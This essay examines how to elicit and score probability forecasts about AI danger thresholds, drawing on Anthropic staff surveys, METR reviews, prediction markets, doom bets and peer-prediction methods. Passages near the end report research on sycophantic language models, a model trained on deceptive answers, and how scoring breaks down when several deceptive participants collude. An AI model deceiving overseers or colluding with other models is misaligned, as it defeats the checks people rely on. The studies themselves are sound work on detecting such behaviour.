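### What "0 of 16" leaves open

"0 of 16" is the number of people who chose a particular answer, not a probability close to zero. METR, which saw the questions, pointed out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All sixteen people would have chosen that answer whether they gave the event a 45% chance or a 1% chance.

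Alice's umbrella in section 3 shows only whether her belief in rain is above or below 0.4, and this question likewise has a single cutoff, at 0.5. That cutoff suits a company that would act only when a crossing was more likely than not. A company that would want stricter safeguards at a 10% chance should ask whether the chance is above 10%. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff write any percentage.

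Anthropic had a fair reason to contact the five people whose first answers suggested that the threshold was within reach, because several of them had also answered that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help, or had estimated that they gained very little from using it. In effect, the company was checking their answers for coherence. It reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, although one of them, as section 1 mentioned, never directly answered the question.

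It checked only these five, which can make a count less accurate. Suppose 20 people take a survey, ten of whom think a crossing is likely, and one in five of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Eight of the first ten and two of the others tick "likely", so the count is ten, which happens to be correct. If the company then talks only to those ten, the two who misread the question withdraw their answers. Nobody contacts the two who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, so the count falls to eight and is now wrong, even though every conversation was honest.

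METR adds that staff may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The form may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title named the safeguard level in question, and the table with the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

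Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and all sincerely answered no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could disagree with them (at that share, a sample of 16 would contain no dissenters about one time in 20). Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its employees to learn how AI was changing their work. Choosing whom to ask is harder than finding enough people, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do.

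The staff's first answers about Mythos Preview were nearly the same as those about Opus 4.6. In each survey, about five people considered the threshold within reach. Yet Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend. Perhaps the staff had come to expect more of an entry-level researcher, or the surveys were too small to detect the difference.

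### Feeling faster

Anthropic also asks its staff how much more they get done with a model. For Opus 4.6, the answers ranged from 30% to 700% more, with a median of 100%. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by October 2026, staff responding to informal emoji polls on Slack put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

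People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Models have improved greatly since then, so the direction of the effect has very likely changed, but the trial still shows that sincere impressions can be badly wrong. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a later METR survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimates of the change in the *value* of the work had medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

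A figure like "four times as productive" needs a definition before anyone can believe it to any degree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines one such figure, from the Mythos Preview system card, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff lacked the model but did four hours of work in every hour. This resembles Ramsey's method because it defines the quantity by a choice. The survey of Opus 4.5 users included a similar question, and most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code.

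In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not on the team that assessed Anthropic, gives a reason to take the 12 seriously. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, research ideas must be arriving two to three times as fast, because growth in the computing power used for training has not sped up to match. Ideas also need computing power for experiments, so under a simple economic model the gain in labour must be the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

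Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with the staff's own estimate, but calls it very uncertain. The agreement is some evidence, but each step allows a wide enough range of values that a poll result of 5 or 20 would not have looked very surprising either.

### A threshold crossed on expectation

Anthropic has since replaced the question about entry-level researchers with one about the speed of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the rules in force since July 2026, the company crosses the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

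In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

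Suppose someone's belief about the speed-up follows a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3. They would then give a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance somewhat, but not to near zero. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", leaves out this probability, because it would describe a 2% chance as naturally as a 46% chance.

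METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. For its accompanying study of the company's pace, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's figure is also a small group's judgement, but its advantage over "not yet" is that METR published the spread.

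Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In early November, it stated in its S-1, the filing US companies make before going public, that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended S-1 of November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

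A threshold that depends on what a company expects is a threshold on a degree of belief, but Cotra states the rule without a probability. Two officers who both believe to degree 0.6 that progress will double could therefore disagree about whether they "expect" it without either being mistaken. Where a company announces its expectation may also affect how early it does so. Investors may sue if a share filing omits a known risk, which gives the company a reason to declare early in a filing that it has reached the threshold. It does not have that reason in a safety report.

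### Reasons to shade a figure

Staff at AI companies often own shares or options, and nobody has measured how this affects their safety forecasts. Even the direction of the effect is unclear, because news that a model has crossed a danger threshold might lower the company's value by delaying a release, or raise it by showing how capable the model is. The best evidence on how a stake in a company affects staff forecasts comes from Google, which ran markets where employees traded on company forecasts. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that the prices were too optimistic about the company, especially on and just after days when its shares rose. This bias was strongest among new employees.

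The same study found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. They may have shared information or deferred to one another, and we cannot tell which from the trades alone. At Anthropic, a Slack poll normally lets everyone see who has already voted for what, and the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey reached people by direct message, so neither was anonymous.

Confidentiality limits what staff can put on record even when they want to be frank. If a researcher who has seen a secret test result raises a public forecast from 30% to 80%, the change reveals the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and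 a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Fear of dismissal became more concrete on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

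For anyone collecting forecasts, the remaining staff's beliefs about the case matter more than who is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even a small perceived risk of dismissal can outweigh the reward for an honest forecast. Suppose a researcher believes to degree 0.8 that a model is dangerous and will be paid $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected payment by $9. If losing the job would cost the researcher $200,000, and the researcher believes the honest report raises the chance of losing it by one in 10,000, the expected loss from reporting honestly is $20, which exceeds the $9 gain.

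Staff may speak more freely to journalists. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relays a November 24 report by the news site Axios that employees at both companies feared their most advanced internal models had become too powerful to release safely. This is much more alarming than the companies' official assessments, but such a report gives no number to compare with the official one. A person might fear a release with a 5% chance of disaster or a 90% chance, and employees who talk to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues.

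### Insurance against bad news

Ben's bets in section 4 overstated his belief, because a dollar would be worth more to him if he lost his job. Owning shares can have the same effect. Suppose all of Clara's savings are in shares of the AI company where she works. They will be worth $400,000 if the company releases its next model on time, and $100,000 if the model crosses the danger threshold and the company holds it back. Her degree of belief in the second outcome is 0.2. Like the cautious person in section 2, she values sums of money by their square roots, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has $100,000 as when she has $400,000.

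A colleague offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the company holds the model back. At a price of q dollars, the ticket is worth buying if

0.2 × 2(1 − q) > 0.8 × q

which is true for any price below 1/3. Clara will therefore pay up to 33 cents, and an observer who reads her betting quotient as her belief will get 33% instead of 20%. If another employee had the same belief and the same taste for money, but owned shares that would rise from $100,000 to $400,000 on the news, the highest price would be 11 cents. Three people who all believe the same thing could then have betting quotients of 11%, 20% and 33%, the middle one belonging to somebody with no shares.

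A proper scoring rule does not solve this. If Clara receives a small cash reward under the Brier rule, her best report is also 33%. Paying her in chances of a prize removes the effect of ordinary caution, but it also fails because the prize is worth more to her after bad news. Her motive to misreport disappears only once she has enough insurance. At 20 cents each, she would want 300,000 tickets, which would leave her with $340,000 whatever happened.

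In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) used theory and experiments to study how reports under a proper scoring rule change when the experimenter raises the payments, when the forecaster has a financial stake in the event, and when the forecaster can hedge, meaning take another action that offsets a loss. They found complicated distortions and doubted that such rules recover people's true beliefs outside simple settings. The experimental results in *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco and colleagues, 2010) were more reassuring. Hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very obvious, though many people did hedge when it was obvious and the incentive was strong.

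Clara knows what her shares are worth, so she could easily see the opportunity to hedge. But a $50 forecasting prize would barely offset a $300,000 loss, and most people in her position would probably not bother to work out the best probability to report. Hedging is a more serious concern where staff can place large bets for real money.

### Betting inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens, and the market price serves as a probability. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, is the largest study of such markets inside companies. It covers trading at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. These markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some traders had their own reasons to want a certain price. The markets were still more accurate than the companies' expert forecasters, with a mean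 squared error up to 25% lower. This corresponds to a typical error up to about 13% smaller, after taking the square root.

The clearest fault was the optimism at Google, which shrank over time. Traders with more experience and better past results bet against the bias, and less skilled traders tended to drop out. So an internal market can correct for employees' wishful thinking, but it needs many questions that settle quickly. Google's staff traded on matters such as whether a product would launch on time. An AI company judges whether a model has reached a danger threshold only a few times a year and seldom gets a clear answer, so wishful traders would have little chance to lose money and drop out.

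Employees of an AI company can also influence the events they forecast. An engineer who has paid $2,000 for 10,000 tickets on a late release will receive $10,000 if the release is late, and may be able to delay it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) works out how much manipulation of this kind to expect and how it would affect prices. Well-meant influence also causes trouble for measurement. If managers see a price of 80 cents on a dangerous result and change the training plan, the result may never happen, and the forecast would then count as a mistake even though it was useful.

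Market prices can also reveal secrets. If the price of a ticket on crossing the threshold rises from 30 cents to 70 cents in an afternoon, everyone who can see the market can infer that someone has new evidence. A company that redacts most of an evaluator's best evidence is unlikely to want all its staff to see that price.

Public markets already take bets on such questions. In October 2026 traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing its AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The article advises investors to take the figure seriously because the traders have real money at risk. That gives traders a reason to use what they know, but outsiders may know very little about a decision that a few executives will make in private. Those executives and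 their staff could easily profit by trading, and their trades would make the price more accurate, but they may also break their employment contracts, the market's rules or insider trading law. If they stay away for that reason, the price mostly reflects the beliefs of people without inside knowledge.

### Which forecasters expected too little

Outsiders have recently forecast the speed of AI progress less accurately than people inside AI companies, even though insiders have many reasons to shade their forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on questions of all kinds) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

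Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

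Company leaders gain when investors expect rapid progress, but they also see unreleased models, so their incentive to exaggerate doesn't prove that they do. Todd's comparison can't separate these two explanations for their forecasts, because an honest insider and a habitual booster will both look accurate in a period of rapid progress. The many forecasts are also not independent tests. If AI moves faster than someone expects, their forecasts for revenue, benchmarks and much else will all be too low, so 18 months of data are closer to one observation than to dozens. A good record of forecasting how fast AI will improve is also weak evidence of whether someone will admit that a model is dangerous.

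### Three ways to ask

A company that wants honest probabilities from its staff could collect anonymous forecasts and score them later, run an internal market with play money, or have an outside body collect and keep the answers.

| Design | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous scored forecasts | Fear of managers and colleagues | In a small team, a person's role or style may give them away |
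| Internal market with play money | Careless answers, and hedging with cash | Leaks, influence over the outcome, and optimism until traders gain experience |
| Answers held by an outside body | Selective follow-up, and managers seeing who gave which answer | The company may control what the body can see and publish |

An outside body seems the best choice for collecting staff forecasts about danger thresholds. It could give each employee a code, to score their forecasts over time without revealing names to the company. It could ask in confidence how much each person stands to gain or lose from the outcome, and check whether those with more shares give different probabilities. It could put any follow-up questions to everybody, or to a random selection, whatever their first answers were. A flat fee for taking part would give nobody a reason to hedge. It would also give them less reason to think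 hard, but the corporate markets worked reasonably well with weak incentives.

The outside body has to be independent enough to publish bad news. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey in spring 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole publication, but it did not use that right and redacted nothing. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. By November Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it did so heavily. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, however, and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. A table of how often staff forecasts came true should be easier to release than the evidence METR saw, particularly after a year's delay.

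Building such a table would take time. If 16 employees each answer 25 questions, the outside body has 400 forecasts but only 25 outcomes. If all 16 give an event 80% and it does not happen, they have made one shared mistake. Questions on release dates, benchmark scores and test results would add outcomes fastest, but a researcher who is well calibrated about release dates may still be badly calibrated about danger.

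No AI company appears to have published a calibration record for its staff, and Anthropic missed an easy chance to start one. Its question to staff about Opus 4.6 had a three-month deadline. METR later observed that the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research, so those who answered "unlikely" were probably right. If they had given percentages instead of all choosing the same answer, someone who wrote 1% would now have a Brier penalty of 0.0001, and someone who wrote 45% would have one of about 0.20. Scoring them would still require a judgement, because the question was about what the model could have done with better tools, and perhaps nobody tried hard enough to find out.

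## What can be measured when no outcome will settle the bet

Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check than answers to a survey question with a three-month deadline. If the safety researcher bets that a future model will kill everyone and turns out to be right, nobody will be left to pay or collect. People could still settle a bet on a lesser disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but such events are so rare that we can hardly tell a careful estimate of 1% from a careless 0.1%. Other questions never get an agreed answer. If a company decides not to release a model, nobody will learn what the model would have done in public use.

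Tests of coherence need no outcome, but a coherent set of probabilities can contain either figure.

### A one-in-a-hundred event

Suppose that disasters of a certain kind have a true chance of 1% each time the question comes up. One forecaster always states 1% and another always states 0.1%. By the formula in section 3, the second forecaster's expected Brier penalty is higher by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

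per question. If each forecaster receives $100 minus $100 times the penalty, understating the risk tenfold costs less than one cent. The Brier score treats this error exactly like saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors near zero. Under that score, the expected cost of saying 0.1% is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

which is almost 90 times the cost of saying 50.9% instead of 50%. But even this score cannot separate the forecasters until something happens. Each time a question passes without a disaster, the forecaster who said 0.1% does slightly better under both rules. The table gives the chance that this forecaster, who is wrong, still has the better total score.

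| Questions | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 500 | 12% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% |

We can do better by counting disasters. Suppose we wait for 630 questions and side with the 1% forecaster if there have been at least three disasters. If the true chance is 1%, we will be wrong 5% of the time, and if it is 0.1%, less than 3% of the time. A company with four new models a year and one such question for each would need more than 150 years, and at a true chance of 1% it would have about six disasters in that time. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about successive models from one company are not.

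### Paying the pessimist first

People can bet on the end of the world if the person who doubts it pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world counts as surviving if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

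To find fair terms, let A be the payment now and R the repayment, both in today's money. Let G be the amount to which a dollar would grow by the deadline in a safe investment, after inflation. A lender who gives the end of the world a probability d expects to gain if (1 − d)R is more than AG. A borrower who gives it a probability e expects to gain if (1 − e)R is less than AG. Both will therefore accept if

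AG / (1 − d) < R < AG / (1 − e)

Such an R always exists if the borrower is more pessimistic than the lender. The borrower's break-even belief is e = 1 − AG/R. For a loan of $100 now, repaid with $200 after 13 years, this belief depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Interest rate a year, after inflation | Break-even belief that the world will end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
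| 5.5% | about 0% |

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% interest. If he could otherwise borrow only at 6%, he should have taken Caplan's money even if he was certain that the world would survive. Any long loan is partly a bet on the end of the world, because the borrower will not have to repay it if the world ends.

The lender also has to worry about default, because a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. A lender who sees a 1% chance of doom and a 20% chance that a surviving borrower will default expects repayment with a probability of 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. This lender will ask for the same terms as one who trusts the borrower completely but sees a 21% chance of doom.

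The pessimist may also value money more now than later, either to enjoy the time left or to work on preventing the disaster. Ignoring interest, someone who values a dollar today twice as much as a dollar in 2030 breaks even on Caplan's terms without expecting any disaster. An old person who doesn't care about their heirs might take the money because they expect to die before the deadline. When the payment is only $100, the publicity may matter more than the money.

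Ramsey's method cannot remove these distortions. It requires outcomes of every value to be available whether or not the proposition is true, and no experimenter can deliver a prize after the world has ended. The person must therefore choose between money now and money later, and the experimenter cannot tell from a preference for money now whether the person expects doom or is impatient.

Greg Colbourn has since taken the pessimist's side in two similar bets. In one, Caplan paid him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. The other is for €10,000 and runs to the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. The lender guessed that the risk of extinction was one in ten million a year. The bet shows that the two disagree,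 but it cannot test either figure, because a lender who put the risk at one in a hundred could accept the same terms.

### Answers more common than expected

Economists and psychologists have developed ways to score answers against other people's answers instead of an outcome. The simplest is to pay people for agreeing with the majority, but then anyone with an unusual opinion has a reason to hide it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted. Each person gives an answer and also estimates what share of the group will give each answer. The score for the answer is

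ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose a large group of safety staff read the same test results, and each decides whether the model looks dangerous. They know that 40% of the group will say "dangerous" if the evidence of danger is strong and 10% if it is weak, and they initially consider both cases equally likely. Someone who finds the model dangerous should then believe to degree 0.8 that the evidence is strong, and so expect 34% of the group to say "dangerous". Someone who finds it safe should believe this to degree 0.4, and expect 22% to say "dangerous". If the evidence is strong, 40% say "dangerous" but the geometric average of the predictions is 26.2%, so the score for that answer is ln(0.40/0.262), or 0.42. If the evidence is weak, the score for the same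 answer is −0.83.

| Reader's real opinion | Expected score for "dangerous" | Expected score for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Safe | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Both kinds of reader do best by telling the truth if they expect the others to do so, even though the first kind expect to be in the minority. The method works because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes this as the false consensus effect, in which people who give an answer tend to think that others are more likely to give it too. To learn about probabilities, a company could offer answers such as "below 1%" and "1% to 10%".

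*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which the serum made people more honest in online surveys. But honesty does not protect a group from a shared mistake. If all the staff misread the same table, conclude that the model is safe, and expect the others to agree, everyone scores ln(1/1) = 0 and the scores don't reveal the mistake.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the serum to train language models not to give in to users' opinions. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one model and treated each as a separate respondent. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy when users stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers.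 Three of the five models they tried changed little on this test.

Prelec's reasoning may not explain the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, which the theory does not account for. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to every question. Mytsyk and colleagues also point out that the serum would reward a group just as much if every member reported the opposite of what they believed, and that training a model this way would preserve any mistaken beliefs it had.

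### Helping to predict a colleague

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores each answer by how well it helps to predict someone else's. In the example above, a scorer who knows the odds starts with a 25% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will say "dangerous". The scorer raises the forecast to 34% if a reader says "dangerous" and lowers it to 22% if the reader says "safe". The reader then receives the logarithmic score of the new forecast. A reader who finds the model dangerous believes the chance is 34%, so under a proper rule they expect to score best by saying "dangerous". The method's drawback is that the scorer has to know the odds, which Prelec's method does not require.

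Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model as the scorer. It estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's, and the second model's score is the increase in log probability. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters. The training worked less well when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly instead.

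This is encouraging for anyone who has to check a model more capable than they are. But the scores correlated with accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasts of catastrophe are probably more like the subjects where the method did badly than like mathematics.

The method can also fail when too many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. The method worked better with a smaller scorer. Qiu and colleagues prove that a participant does better by being honest when the others are honest, but their theorems do not cover collusion.

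### Forecasting the other team

Some policy questions have no outcome because they concern what would have happened otherwise. We might ask how likely an accident is with and without a certain safeguard. But AI companies tend to add safeguards to the models they worry about, so a forecaster could honestly give a higher probability of an accident with the safeguard. Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with COVID-19 mask mandates, which governments were more likely to impose when many people were dying. They therefore ask forecasters to suppose that the policy starts at once and everything else stays the same. Nobody can observe both cases, so the forecasts need another kind of score.

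In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate teams and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and reach a good estimate, their best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They might all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful modelling, the other two can win only by matching that person's answer of 500 million. The method therefore depends on the forecasters' reputations.

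Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score their forecasts. The groups' median error scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better and one unit is a standard deviation in the unscored group. On a measure that used each forecaster's whole range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the superforecasters.

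So predicting a good panel's forecast can replace an outcome on ordinary questions, but nobody knows which panel is good at forecasting catastrophes. In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but the forecasters' estimates of total deaths were too low. In August 2020, their combined median for deaths that year was 280,000, and the true number was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and the country had passed 300,000 for that year by the end of September.

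Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to leave out what only they know. Suppose the safety researcher has seen a secret test result and believes to degree 0.3 that a model is dangerous, but expects the other team's median to be 5%. The researcher is then paid most for reporting 5%. Large teams that share information reduce this problem, but AI companies restrict who can see such results. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average the difference was only about 15%.

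### When the respondents are copies

Nobody seems to have published a test of reciprocal scoring on language models. Two copies of one model would probably score very well, because each could predict the other's answer by giving its own. Their score would measure the model's consistency rather than its accuracy.

All of these methods learn less from respondents who make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. If n judges all have the same correlation r with one another, together they are worth about

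n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For these ten, that is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five. If 64 copies of one model had a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 1.2. Choosing models from different developers does not solve the problem, because Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies.

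In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models and tried five methods of combining them. One method, which applies Prelec's idea to finding the truth, picked the "surprisingly popular" answer. No method reliably beat a single answer, and on forecasting questions all five performed at chance. On a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at finding the truth, so they might score well on reciprocal forecasts while being wrong.

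The models agreed more often than chance would predict even when they had to choose a letter from A to D after seeing a string of random characters, which shared facts cannot explain. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added little variety, changing a model's most common answer to a question only 2.9% of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that resampling one model repeats its errors. Agreement between its answers can still be a well-calibrated guide to which are right, but taking more samples does not correct the errors those answers share.

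### A record on nearby questions

Another approach is to score people on questions that do resolve, and trust the best scorers on those that don't. In August 2026, three people staked $60,000 against two others' $240,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those odds, the first side breaks even at a probability of 20%. Such growth would be a sign of very powerful AI, and the winners could collect. But people who expect it may still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely or almost impossible.

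The largest test of whether forecasting records transfer is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. On that question, the Brier penalties are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, and the logarithmic penalties are 3.8 and 2.5.

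The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both expected too much of green technology, the experts more so. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Each group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than its typical member's.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-term risks. A real connection could easily have gone undetected, because the participants differed little in accuracy and 38 questions, some closely related, give only a rough ranking. The results therefore don't show that forecasting skill fails to transfer, but for now they give us little reason to prefer one forecaster's estimate of extinction risk to another's.

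A strong forecasting record may cover only part of a forecast. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most research by 2030, a 20% chance that people will then lose control of it, and a 10% chance that this will lead to a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by this route. Scoring can test the person's judgement on the first step within a few years, but the result also depends on the last two estimates. It would still be 1% if they were swapped, and would be about 10% if both were about 45%.

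Researchers can test a language model's small probabilities more easily than a person's, by asking it about thousands of unlikely events that will resolve within weeks and checking whether the events it gives 1% happen ten times as often as those it gives 0.1%. This would solve the problem of small numbers for ordinary rare events, but it would not show that the model is calibrated about catastrophes. Calibration can get much worse on unfamiliar questions, as it did for the model Damani and colleagues trained.

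The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Naming a judge gets around the lack of an agreed definition, but it meant that participants had to forecast Bostrom's opinion as well as the progress of AI.
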